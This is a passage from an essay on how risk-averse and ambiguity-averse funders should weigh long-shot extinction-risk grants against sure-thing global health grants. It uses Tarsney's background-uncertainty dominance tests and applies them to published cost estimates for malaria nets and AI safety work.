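Background uncertainty can overturn Pettigrew's result, because the Happy Future Fund has the higher expected value and REU respects dominance. But the background has to be extremely wide. A Laplace background needs a scale of about 2 × 10¹⁸ happy years before the Fund dominates doing nothing, by the riskiness test of Mu and colleagues. At 70 happy years per life, that is about 3 × 10¹⁶ LE, compared with 10¹¹ LE for the one-in-a-billion grant. A funder with k = 1.5 would switch to the Fund at a smaller scale, around 4 × 10¹⁶ happy years, or 6 × 10¹⁴ LE.

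The gap arises because choosing the one-in-a-billion grant loses at most 100 lives, whereas saving humanity could lead to 10¹⁹ years of misery. Background uncertainty is therefore a good answer to the worry that a grant will fail, but a much weaker answer to worries about what humanity will do if it survives.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far, Pettigrew's argument applies only to risk-averse donors. He extends it to everyone with the principle that when we choose for other people and the choice could harm them, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. For example, a climber leading a roped group of eight must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, so on this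 principle even a risk-neutral funder should choose cautiously on their behalf.

Buchak defends a stricter principle, that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. She suggests that giving the worse half of outcomes five times the weight of the better half is about as cautious as is reasonable. With a power function, that weighting corresponds to k ≈ 2.6, well above the 1.5 that Pettigrew needs.

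Mogensen objects that respecting people's attitudes to risk does not support using them in this way. In his example, a draw from 100 tickets decides what two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, receive.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5M, Beom-seok $1M | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1M |
| Gamble F | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $5M | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $0 |

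Both people have the usual Allais preferences, so both prefer F, which gives Afryea $1 million for certain and Beom-seok the 10 per cent chance of $5 million. But whichever ticket comes up, both gambles award the same two prizes, sometimes with the recipients swapped. If both people get the same welfare from the same money, total welfare is identical, and someone who cares only about the total must be indifferent. Choosing F because both people prefer it therefore requires a moral reason other than total welfare. Pettigrew's method applies a shared risk function to total welfare, so it leaves out the two people's preference for F.

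Mogensen's other objection concerns people who may never exist. If we respect people's attitudes to risk by adding up each person's own risk-weighted welfare, we need a welfare level for every person in every outcome. Someone who is never born has no welfare level, and if humanity goes extinct, most of the people concerned will never be born.

One possible repair is to calculate each person's risk-weighted welfare assuming a particular population exists, then apply REU across the possible populations. But Mogensen gives a counterexample in which adding a person with a life worth living to one outcome, while leaving everyone else as they were, lowers the gamble's score from 6.67 to 4.56. The extra person makes two outcomes contain the same population, so the method applies the penalty for risk twice.

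Pettigrew replied in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that a utilitarian has to justify her choice of risk function, but not her final decision, to the people affected. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes but leaves open how to choose under uncertainty. He compares this to choosing for two people who have the same evidence but reasonably assign different probabilities to a rise in the stock market. The utilitarian has to use some probabilities, and using ones she can justify to them doesn't change what she values.

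Mogensen answers that if consequences are the only source of moral reasons, she is not obliged to prefer other people's risk function to her own. Telling Afryea and Beom-seok that E is optimal under their shared risk function would not satisfy them either, because E and F tie under every risk function.

Mogensen's objection is more convincing than Pettigrew's argument, at least for a funder who accepts longtermism because only outcomes matter. It defeats the claim that risk-neutral funders must adopt other people's risk aversion, but it doesn't affect Pettigrew's more limited claim about a funder who is herself risk-averse about the state of the world.

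### Wanting to make a difference

Many people who prefer safe causes are averse to risk in the difference they make, not in the state of the world. Greaves and colleagues describe Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and believes that each of two health charities has a 50 per cent chance of doing no good in the long run. He thinks one is slightly better in expectation, but he splits the money because this might cut his chance of achieving nothing to 25 per cent. Evie is convinced that preventing extinction has the highest expected value, but she prefers global health because her money has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing extinction.

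A funder can test herself with another of their examples. A fair coin flip determines how good the world will be, and she can add to its value by choosing option A or option B. The table uses one version of their numbers.

| Total value of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| She does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| She chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| She chooses B | 10 | 22 |

Suppose the rest of the universe contains 10 units of value if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, while option B adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails. Someone who wants to be sure of having helped may well choose A. But the total is equally likely to be 10 or 20 under A, and 10 or 22 under B, so B's total stochastically dominates A's. If she still wants A, her caution is about her own contribution rather than the total.

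Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences cannot come from pure benevolence, which is a wish for the world to be better. They find the same self-regard in simpler cases. Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a child before Abdullah, the better rescuer, can. Jon hopes a landslide is severe because he could then save six people instead of two, even though 14 others would die instead of one.

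They also describe how several people with this attitude can together produce a worse outcome. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. Because each donor is averse to risk in his own impact, both choose the safe project, and together they save four lives and do some harm. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives and done no harm. The same could happen if several foundations each avoided projects that are risky individually but safe as a set.

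This second cost is less damaging than the violation of dominance. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that two people who care only about the state of the world can also end up with a result that is certain to be worse, if one is more risk-averse than the other. They also note that Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by caring about the difference they make together. A funder who thinks this way has to decide whom to include in the group, and the more people she includes, the closer she comes to caring about the whole world.

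Difference-making risk aversion needs a baseline too. The difference an action makes is the gap between its result and the result of doing nothing. An individual donor may know what doing nothing means, but the meaning is less clear for a foundation that has to spend its budget somewhere.

A donor who remains risk averse about the difference she makes might say that saving hundreds of children would make her life meaningful, while a failed attempt to prevent extinction would not. Greaves and colleagues reply that this is hard to defend if the meaning was supposed to come from benevolence, because she is now choosing something other than benevolence. But they don't call the preference immoral, and they allow that compassion or justice may also draw people towards global health. She could also focus on the difference she makes as a practical rule, since she knows far more about what a bed net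 does than about the total value of the universe.

These are respectable reasons for a person giving away her own money, though the appeal to a meaningful life is much weaker for a grantmaker spending someone else's. Either way, if background uncertainty is wide enough for the long shot to dominate, a donor who chooses the 100 lives shouldn't describe her choice as the cautious way to do the most good.

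### Unknown probabilities

A funder might accept a grant with a small but known chance of success, but refuse the actual grant because nobody knows whether its chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In the standard example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins.

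One model, which Greaves and colleagues describe, gives the funder a set of probability distributions instead of one. She values an option at

(1 − α) × its highest expected utility + α × its lowest expected utility,

where the highest and lowest are taken across the set, and α runs from 0 to 1 and measures her pessimism. If she thinks the unknown urn gives her a chance of winning between 40 and 60 per cent, she prefers the known urn whenever α is above one half.

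Greaves and colleagues point out that this attitude favours near-term causes only if it is about the difference she makes. We know a good deal from trials about what bed nets do, but we have no comparable evidence for most work on extinction risk, though estimates for asteroid defence are better grounded than most. The total value of the world, however, is extremely ambiguous whatever she funds, because nobody knows how likely extinction is. We have no particular reason to think that a grant to reduce the risk makes the total more ambiguous. Near-term grants also have long-run effects that nobody can predict.

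Ambiguity aversion about one's own impact can lead a group to do less good, in the same way as risk aversion. Suppose two donors bet on opposite colours, and a winning bet saves 10 lives with the known urn and 10.5 with the unknown one. If both bet on the same draw from the same urn, exactly one wins. If both donors have α above about 0.62, they choose the known urn and are certain to save 10 lives together, when they could have been certain to save 10.5.

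The argument from background uncertainty still applies to a funder who cares about the total, but the condition is stricter because the long shot must dominate the safe grant on every distribution in her set. If it does, its highest and lowest expected utilities are both higher than the safe grant's, so she must choose it however pessimistic she is. If her estimates of p run from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million, whether the condition holds depends on the lowest estimate. The Laplace background then needs a scale of about 10¹⁴ LE, a thousand times the scale needed for a known chance of one in a billion.

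If her set also includes a distribution on which the grant makes extinction more likely overall, no background with a finite expected value is wide enough, because the long shot has the lower expected value on that distribution. More uncertainty about distant galaxies will not help a funder with this worry, who needs evidence that the grant won't backfire.

### How much the attitude changes the ranking

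Rethink Priorities put these attitudes into a model in 2023 and compared projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The "risky" existential-risk project had larger expected benefits than the "conservative" one, but it was less likely to have any effect and more likely to make things worse. In the long-term versions, the effects lasted between 10,000 and 100,000 years.

The model's REU calculation ranked eight states of the world, defined by whether hens were suffering greatly, whether shrimp were, and whether a catastrophe had destroyed the value of the future. Its difference-making version instead ranked the possible effects of the donation, from most harmful to most helpful. The table gives results from the revised version of November 2023. A score of 5 means 10⁵ units of value per $1,000, and a score of −5 means a loss of 10⁵ units. The units can differ between columns,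 so scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | REU, moderate | Difference-making REU, moderate | REU with high ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky existential-risk project | 5.0 | 4.3 | −5.3 | −4.2 |
| Long-term conservative existential-risk project | 4.6 | 3.9 | −3.8 | 3.6 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

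Under world-level risk aversion, the risky existential-risk project still ranks far above the malaria charity, as it does under expected value. Difference-making risk aversion makes the same project worse than doing nothing, by about 200,000 units per $1,000. Under ambiguity aversion, the risky project is also harmful, but the conservative existential-risk project stays ahead of everything else in the table.

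Mild difference-making caution is enough to produce this result. Suppose a donor would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3 per cent chance of saving 1,000. According to Rethink Priorities, she would reject all the existential-risk projects in the model. With a power function, her k would be about 1.3.

The pattern is more reliable than the scores, because many of the inputs were guesses. The scores also depend heavily on how long the benefit lasts. When the effects last only 100 to 1,000 years, the risky project scores 3.2 under expected value, about the same as the hen campaigns. The REU calculation leaves out the possibility of a long, miserable future, so it cannot test Pettigrew's worry. Rethink Priorities listed future suffering as a possible extension.

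In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, using a newer model that includes attitudes to risk. The fund's first round distributed more than $700,000. Donors can enter their own assumptions through a tool called Donor Compass (Rethink Priorities, *Cross-Cause Fund* update). The model recommends how to divide money among whole funds, so its allocations are not updated scores for the 2023 projects.

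## Testing one grant against the background

To find out whether background uncertainty settles the choice between two grants, a funder needs four numbers: the number of lives the sure-thing grant saves (s), the probability that the long-shot grant succeeds (p), the value of success (a) and the IQR of her background uncertainty. The test has three steps.

1. Check that p × a is greater than s. If it isn't, the long shot has no advantage in expected value and cannot dominate.
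2. Divide s by p. For 100 lives against a one-in-a-billion chance, the answer is 10¹¹.
3. Compare the answer with the IQR. If the prize is far larger than the background, the long shot dominates once the IQR is about 1.4 times s/p.

The size of the prize, *a*, matters only in the first step, which is surprising because estimates of it range from 10¹⁶ lives to 10⁵² or more.

### The Necessity Theorem

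The Sufficiency Theorem gives a condition that guarantees dominance. Tarsney's Necessity Theorem gives a condition without which dominance is impossible. With Δ and Δ⁻ as before, option O can dominate option P only if

max Δ(x) > max ∫Δ⁻(x − y)β(y)dy,

where each maximum is taken over all values of x.

The left side is O's biggest lead over P at any level, considering the two options alone. The right side, which takes the background into account, is the most that O's shortfalls can reduce the chance of reaching any particular total.

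The long shot's chance of reaching any level between s and a is higher than the other grant's by p, so the left side is p. Its chance of reaching any level up to s is lower by 1 − p, so the right side is (1 − p) times the highest probability that the background distribution gives to any interval of length s.

The long shot does nothing unless it succeeds, so it can raise the chance of reaching any given total by at most p. The sure-thing grant lifts the world to a given total whenever the background falls short of that total by no more than s. If the probability of such a shortfall is greater than p for even one total, the long shot doesn't dominate the sure thing, even if its prize is infinite.

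Tarsney turns this into a rule of thumb. Half of the probability lies within the IQR, so the average density there is 0.5/IQR. Some interval of length s must therefore have a probability of at least 0.5 × s/IQR. No such interval can have a probability above s times the peak density, and the peak is usually not much higher than the average, by a factor of 1.39 for a Laplace distribution and 1.27 for a Cauchy. As long as the factor is below four, the lowest p that the theorem allows is within roughly a factor of two of

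s ÷ IQR.

If the sure-thing grant saves 10 lives and the IQR is 10⁹ LE, a long shot with a probability much below 10⁻⁸ cannot dominate.

The rule gives limited support to the common idea that we may ignore very small probabilities. Unlike a fixed cut-off, Tarsney's threshold applies to the combined probability of all the good outcomes, so a funder cannot ignore many small chances one at a time. The probability at which the long shot dominates also rises tenfold if the funder gives up ten times as many lives, and falls to a tenth if the background is ten times wider.

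The threshold also protects her from Pascal's mugger. Suppose the money in her wallet would otherwise do 0.01 LE of good and her IQR is 10⁹ LE. She may keep the wallet if she thinks the chance that he will deliver is below about 10⁻¹¹, whatever he promises.

### The exact threshold for a Laplace background

The Necessity Theorem rules grants out but doesn't rule any in. To find the exact threshold, we can compare how much each grant raises the chance of reaching a total of x. The sure-thing grant lifts the world to x if the background, B, is below x by at most s. The long shot does so if it succeeds and B is below x by at most a. The long shot therefore dominates if, for every x,

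p × Pr(x − a ≤ B < x) ≥ Pr(x − s ≤ B < x),

and the left side is greater for some x.

Suppose B has a Laplace distribution centred at zero with scale r. (This r has nothing to do with Buchak's risk function.) For any x below the centre, the probability that B is less than x is ½e^(x/r). The probability that B is below x by at most s is then ½e^(x/r) × (1 − e^(−s/r)), and the same expression with a in place of s gives the long shot's interval. The factor ½e^(x/r) cancels, which leaves

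p* = (1 − e^(−s/r)) ÷ (1 − e^(−a/r)).

Above the centre, the condition is easier to meet because the long shot's much longer interval extends back towards the peak of the distribution. The long shot therefore dominates whenever p is at least p*. Mu and colleagues' riskiness test gives the same answer, because someone with the utility function −e^(−x/r) is indifferent between the grants when p equals p*.

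When a number z is small, 1 − e^(−z) is almost equal to z. If both s and a are small compared with r, the formula becomes

p* ≈ s/a.

That is the point at which the two grants have the same expected value, so a risk-averse giver has almost no freedom to depart from it. If a is vast compared with r, the bottom of the fraction is almost exactly 1, and the formula becomes

p* ≈ s/r.

The required probability no longer depends on the prize. The change from one case to the other is fairly quick. The long shot needs a probability only 0.5 per cent higher than expected value would require when a is a hundredth of r, 58 per cent higher when a equals r, and a hundred times as high when a is a hundred times r.

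This test is how the argument avoids fanaticism. Suppose a grant has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives, and the background has a scale of 10⁹ LE. The grant's expected value is 1,000 lives, and it dominates saving 100 lives for certain because its probability of success, p = 10⁻⁶, exceeds p*, which is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. If the grant could instead save a hundred times as many lives but were a hundred times less likely to succeed, its expected value would still be 1,000 lives. But p would then be 10⁻⁸, below the new p* of 10⁻⁷, so the grant would no longer dominate.

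The IQR of a Laplace distribution is 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) times its scale, so the exact threshold for a vast prize is about 1.39 × s/IQR. For a Cauchy background, the same calculation gives about 1.45 × s/IQR.

A wider distribution can largely make up for thin tails. Against a normal background, the one-in-a-billion grant never strictly dominates saving 100 lives. But if the IQR is 1.4 × 10¹² LE, saving 100 lives gives a better chance only of reaching totals more than ten standard deviations below the average, and the probability that the world is that bad is less than 10⁻²⁴. A funder who isn't sure that her background has large tails can therefore ask for an IQR about ten times wider than the Laplace formula requires.

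### One hundred lives against one in a billion

With s = 100 and p = 10⁻⁹, the scale must be at least 10¹¹ LE, so the IQR must be at least 1.4 × 10¹¹ LE. If the funder's IQR is only 10⁹ LE, the minimum that Tarsney defends, then p* is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ and the grant's p is about 140 times too small.

These results depend on how much each grant raises the chance of reaching a given total. The table gives these increases, in trillionths, for IQRs of 10⁹ LE and 10¹² LE.

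| Total value | 100 lives, IQR 10⁹ | Long shot, IQR 10⁹ | 100 lives, IQR 10¹² | Long shot, IQR 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 IQRs below the centre | 1,080 | 8 | 1.1 | 8 |
| At the centre | 69,300 | 500 | 69 | 500 |
| 3 IQRs above the centre | 1,080 | 992 | 1.1 | 992 |
| 4 IQRs above the centre | 270 | 998 | 0.3 | 998 |

With the wider background, the long shot does better in every row. With the narrower one, saving 100 lives gives a better chance of reaching any given total up to about three billion LE above the centre, and the long shot does better for higher totals. A funder who mainly wants to avoid bad or middling worlds then has a reason to save the 100 people, while one who mainly wants an extremely good world has a reason to choose the long shot.

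If a long-shot grant falls below the threshold, dominance therefore doesn't rank it against the sure thing, and either choice is permissible by that standard. Someone who maximizes expected value must still choose the grant.

For dominance to require the sure-thing grant, p would have to be no higher than

(e^(s/r) − 1) ÷ (e^(a/r) − 1).

If success would secure 10¹⁶ lives and the background has a scale of 10¹⁴ LE, that probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁶, while the long shot becomes required at 10⁻¹². Between these figures, the funder may choose either grant. If the scale is 10¹⁸ LE, the two thresholds almost meet, at 0.995 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 1.005 × 10⁻¹⁴, so her attitude to risk can hardly affect the choice.

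For the grant that lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 10⁻³⁰, s/p is 10³² and the IQR has to be about 1.4 × 10³² LE, which is more than 10²³ times Tarsney's minimum.

Tarsney thinks the arguments for dominance are far stronger than the intuition that any rule requiring a one-in-a-billion gamble must be wrong. He concludes that if a wide background makes such a gamble dominant, we have an unexpectedly good reason to take it. He is right that the intuition is weak evidence against dominance. But his conclusion also depends on an estimate of the IQR, and someone who finds the gamble absurd may reasonably examine that estimate more closely before accepting the conclusion.

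### Why the size of the grant doesn't matter

When the prize is vast, the required scale equals the ratio s/p. If a foundation increased its budget a thousandfold, it might choose between saving 100,000 lives and lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million. The ratio would still be 10¹¹, so the verdict would be the same.

The rule also holds for small donors. Someone with a ten-thousandth of the original budget has only a one-in-ten-trillion chance of preventing extinction, but the same money spent on global health would save only a hundredth of a life on average. Evie's chance of one in a trillion trillion is likewise no reason in itself to prefer global health, because she also needs to know how much good her money would do there.

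Saving a hundredth of a life means something like a one per cent chance of saving one person. This uncertainty doesn't affect the test, because the formula depends only on the expected number of lives saved, as long as the lives at stake are few compared with the scale of the background. A health programme with an even chance of saving 200 people or nobody counts the same as one that is certain to save 100.

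Tarsney suggests that advocates of long-term causes could use this ratio to answer the charge of fanaticism. They would have to show that each unit of money raises the probability of a good long-term future by more than the short-term good the same money could do, divided by the IQR.

Changing the size of a grant leaves the test's result unchanged only while returns are constant. Suppose the first $1 million spent on a research programme lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁹ and the tenth lowers it by only 10⁻¹⁰, while each million would save 100 lives elsewhere. The required scale rises from 10¹¹ LE for the first million to 10¹² LE for the tenth. If the background has a scale of 3 × 10¹¹ LE, the first million passes the test and the tenth fails. A funder should therefore test each part of a large grant separately.

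She may also be unsure about p. If she can assign probabilities to its possible values, she should use their probability-weighted average. For example, if a grant has a 1 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 10⁻⁷ and a 99 per cent chance of doing nothing, p is 10⁻⁹.

Uncertainty about the prize needs more care, because averaging a would give too much weight to the largest futures. With a Laplace background, each possible prize counts in the test as

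r × (1 − e^(−a/r)) LE.

A small prize therefore counts for nearly its full size, and no prize counts for more than r. The funder multiplies each prize's counted value by its probability, adds up the results and checks whether the sum is at least s.

Suppose r is 10¹² LE and the grant's chance of success, p, is 10⁻⁹. If success would certainly secure 10⁵² lives, the product of the two is 1,000 LE, ten times what the test requires. If there is only a one per cent chance of such a future, and success is otherwise worth nothing, the product falls to 10 LE and the grant fails, even though its expected value is still 10⁴¹ lives. When nearly all of a grant's expected value comes from one unlikely future, the funder must multiply p by the probability of that future before applying the s/IQR rule.

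### Is extinction a small gamble?

A large background makes a risk-averse giver judge small grants by their expected value, but a grant that affects the chance of extinction may not be small compared with the rest of the universe. We can work out when it is small by assuming that the giver has logarithmic utility and a known, positive background of W.

Saving s lives adds about s/W to her utility. The long shot adds ln(1 + a/W) if it succeeds, so she should choose it if

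p > (s/W) ÷ ln(1 + a/W).

Earth would support roughly 10¹⁶ lives if a billion people at a time lived on it for a billion years. For a future of that size, the two grants have equal expected value at p = 10⁻¹⁴.

| Known background (LE) | Size of the future compared with the background | Lowest p at which she chooses the long shot | Compared with expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 100,000 times as large | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8,700 times as high |
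| 10¹⁴ | 100 times as large | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 22 times as high |
| 10¹⁶ | The same size | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.4 times as high |
| 10²⁰ | One ten-thousandth the size | 10⁻¹⁴ | The same |

If the background is 10²⁰ LE, humanity's future adds little to it, so she chooses by expected value. If it is 10¹¹ LE, about one LE for every human who has lived so far, nearly all the value there will ever be depends on whether humanity survives. Her utility curve bends sharply over that range of outcomes, so she may turn down a long shot even if its expected value is thousands of times that of the sure thing.

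More optimism about the future does little to change her mind. With a background of 10¹¹ LE, raising the prize from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵² lives lowers her threshold only from about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹¹. A prize of 10⁵² also makes extinction a large gamble again at every background in the table. Extinction would be a small gamble on that estimate only if the rest of the universe contained far more than 10⁵² LE, which means many civilisations as large as the one Bostrom imagines for us.

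Thinking that the background is probably enormous isn't enough either. Suppose she assigns a 99 per cent chance to a background of 10²⁰ LE and a one per cent chance to one of 10¹¹ LE. Her threshold is still about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, the same as if she were certain of the smaller figure. An extra life adds a billion times more utility in the emptier world, so that world determines her choice even though it is unlikely.

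The logarithmic test applies less widely than the dominance test. It describes only one attitude to risk, and it can't be used if the total could be negative, because negative numbers have no logarithm. But it shows that the two arguments for following expected value in a large world have the same limit: risk aversion stops mattering only when the prize is small compared with the background, whether the background is known or uncertain. When the prize is vast, the funder has to rely on p being high enough.

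For the one-in-a-billion grant, p is about eleven times this giver's threshold when the background is known to be 10¹¹ LE. She should therefore choose the grant, even though she is far from risk-neutral.

### Grants that could backfire

So far, the worst result of the long shot has been that it achieves nothing. Suppose it also has a probability q of causing an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, with a loss as large as the prize. The 100 lives then hardly affect the calculation. For a Laplace background and a vast prize, the long shot dominates only if the scale is at least about

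a ÷ ln(p/q).

The formula contains *a*, so the size of the future matters again, and a larger future makes the test harder to pass. If success is a thousand times more likely than disaster and 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the scale has to be about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ LE. Without the risk of disaster, 10¹¹ LE would be enough. If 10⁵² lives are at stake at the same odds, the scale has to be about 1.4 × 10⁵¹ LE.

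The same formula shows why the imaginary Happy Future Fund needed such a wide background. The long happy future was 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, so the required scale is 10¹⁹ happy years divided by the natural logarithm of 100, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ happy years.

Making disaster less likely reduces the required scale only slowly, because the formula depends on the logarithm of p/q. Even if success were a million times more likely than disaster, it would only halve. A funder who takes this risk seriously can rarely use background uncertainty to show that everyone must accept the grant, but she may still choose it because its expected value is higher.

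### A borderline case

Tarsney has applied the idea to a case closer to a real donation. His example in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a draft from October 2019, is $1 million spent on reducing existential risk. He assumes this raises the probability that humanity gets through the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He judges such probabilities to be "on the threshold", meaning that the long shot might dominate, or it might have the higher expected value and still be optional.

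He suggests that, for a utilitarian facing an ordinary choice, the line between moderate and minuscule probabilities is probably no higher than 10⁻⁹ and may be considerably lower. That line depends on s, so it varies between grants. At an IQR of 10⁹ LE, a threshold of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a choice with slightly less than one life at stake. The alternative in his example is worth 3,000 years of healthy life, or about 43 lives of 70 years. The threshold at that IQR is therefore about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the grant falls short of it by a factor of three million.

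The grant would be exactly on the threshold if the IQR were about 3 × 10¹⁵ LE. Calling the case borderline therefore means that the funder's uncertainty could reasonably be narrower or wider than that. This is a much stronger claim about the background than Tarsney's minimum of 10⁹ LE, though he allowed that the true figure could be far higher.

In the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. The case for long-term causes may depend either on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious or on accepting fanaticism. He leans towards thinking that background uncertainty is wide enough to make existential-risk work compulsory when it has the higher expected value, but he doesn't consider this result robust.

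The estimate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is also deliberately low, and he thinks it could reasonably be several powers of ten higher. If it were a thousand times higher, an IQR of 3 × 10¹² LE would be enough.

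## What AI safety and extinction-risk grants buy

To apply the dominance test, a funder needs to know the cost of saving a life through a reliable charity and the cost of lowering extinction risk by a given amount. Researchers know the first to within a factor of about four. Published estimates of the second range from under $2 million to $3.5 trillion for the same reduction in risk, and most of them originated as guesses.

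### The price of a life

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes the charity evaluator's largest grant so far, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell expects the money to buy 92 million nets and prevent 67,000 deaths, at a cost of about $4,100 per death prevented.

To reach that figure, GiveWell estimated how many young children malaria would kill, how much nets reduce those deaths and how many more children would sleep under a net because of the grant. It counted only 46 million of the nets as additional, because the Global Fund, the world's largest malaria funder, would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* draws on a systematic review to estimate that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying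 from malaria by 24 to 56 per cent, depending on the area.

They also used a 2023–24 household survey to compare children born in the year after a net campaign with those born just before one. Mortality under the age of five was 16 per cent lower among those born after a campaign, about what GiveWell's model predicts. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so the survey is weak evidence by itself.

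GiveWell's best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and its sensitivity analysis gives 5.4 and 20.8 times as the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the cost per life saved varies inversely with cost-effectiveness, it is about $12,000 at the 25th percentile and $3,200 at the 75th. GiveWell puts the cost of saving a life with vitamin A supplements at $3,500.

The price of saving a life will probably rise as more money arrives. In July 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. It will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, twice its previous limit, and it expects each further dollar to do less good (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). At $100 a year, giving a child fifty more healthy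 years costs $5,000, so $5,000 a life is a reasonable round figure for a funder deciding now.

### Where the risk-reduction figures come from

Nobody can run a trial on human extinction, so a funder looking for p will instead find figures chosen as illustrations. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) illustrates the usual case for extinction-risk work with a reduction in risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar. In basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), the unit people in the field usually use, that is 2.17 per billion dollars, or about $460 million for one basis point.

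Grilo's figure is the median of the funding bars he had collected, not a measurement. A funding bar is the smallest cut in risk per dollar that someone thinks a project should offer to get funded. The bars were for existential risk in general, and Grilo assumed that people would have given similar answers for extinction.

Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, shows how people arrive at such bars. He posted the piece in July 2026 but wrote it years earlier. Several of the bars come from answers to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum about how many 2021 dollars it was worth spending to avoid a 0.01 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. One user, Linch, answered $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the grants available. Another, Khorton, answered $3.5 billion, based on what it would cost to save the lives of people now alive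 by other means. Sempere's own answer at the time was over $70 billion.

These people were answering different questions. Sempere distinguishes what preventing a catastrophe is worth, what a funder should pay if malaria nets are the alternative, and how cheaply the best available projects reduce risk. Only an answer to the last can be used as a funder's p. Khorton was answering the second, so a funder who used that figure for p would be assuming that the two grants do equal good for people now alive, which is part of what she wants to find out.

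For pandemics, Sempere cites an interview in which Ajeya Cotra gave Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. She was discussing research to speed up responses to new pathogens, and meant the figure to be conservative. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* puts the annual cost of cutting overall extinction risk by one basis point between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion, a range of about 3,000-fold.

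Sempere also reports the default project in Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, which cuts existential risk by 0.6 per cent at a cost of $8 billion to $20 billion. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which looks like a mistake. If the 0.6 per cent means percentage points, the reduction is 60 basis points, and each costs $133 million to $333 million. The project was meant as an illustration.

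His estimate for AI safety is more useful because he shows how he built it. He starts from the whole field, on the grounds that its total effect is large enough to have intuitions about, whereas one researcher's chance of averting a catastrophe is not. His inputs are:

- a reduction in existential risk of between 0.01 and 2 per cent, thanks to the field so far
- between 300 and 10,000 people working in it
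- a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year
- an average career so far of three to seven years.

The resulting cost is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point. SoGive, the charity adviser that commissioned the work, suspected that the field had reduced risk by more than estimated, with fewer people and shorter careers, although each person might cost more.

The median cost in Sempere's model is $27 million per basis point of risk reduction, but the mean is $94 billion, because in a few simulated cases the field achieves almost nothing and the cost per basis point becomes extremely high. A funder should not use that mean, because the dominance test needs the average of p, which is the average reduction in risk per dollar. In the model, that average is 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or about $7 million per basis point.

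Sempere's cost estimate is probably too low for the next grant, because it averages over everything the field has done, including its cheapest early work. At a constant cost per percentage point, $7.4 billion would remove all of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI. Sempere thought the people trying to reduce existential risk had between $3 billion and $15 billion to spend, but hardly anyone expects a sum like that to eliminate the risk.

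Sempere also modelled only the positive part of the field's effect, while acknowledging that the total might be negative. People worried about AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their warnings may have persuaded less scrupulous investors that AI was worth building.

### Running the test

At $5,000 per life saved, one dollar saves 0.0002 lives. Dividing that by Grilo's 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ gives an s/p of about 9 × 10⁸ LE. With a Laplace background and a vast prize, the long shot dominates once the IQR reaches 1.3 × 10⁹ LE. This is slightly more than the 10⁹ LE that Tarsney is willing to defend as a minimum.

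If each dollar lowers the risk by ten times as much, an IQR of 1.3 × 10⁸ LE is enough, and a funder who accepts Tarsney's minimum must choose the long shot. If each dollar lowers the risk by a thousandth as much, the required IQR is 1.3 × 10¹² LE, far above Tarsney's minimum.

At $5,000 a life, the IQR she needs (in LE) is about 2.8 times the dollar cost of one basis point. The table applies this ratio to the published figures and to two of Tarsney's examples.

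| Estimate | Cost of one basis point | IQR needed (LE) |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, AI safety field | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 5 × 10⁶ to 3.5 × 10⁹ |
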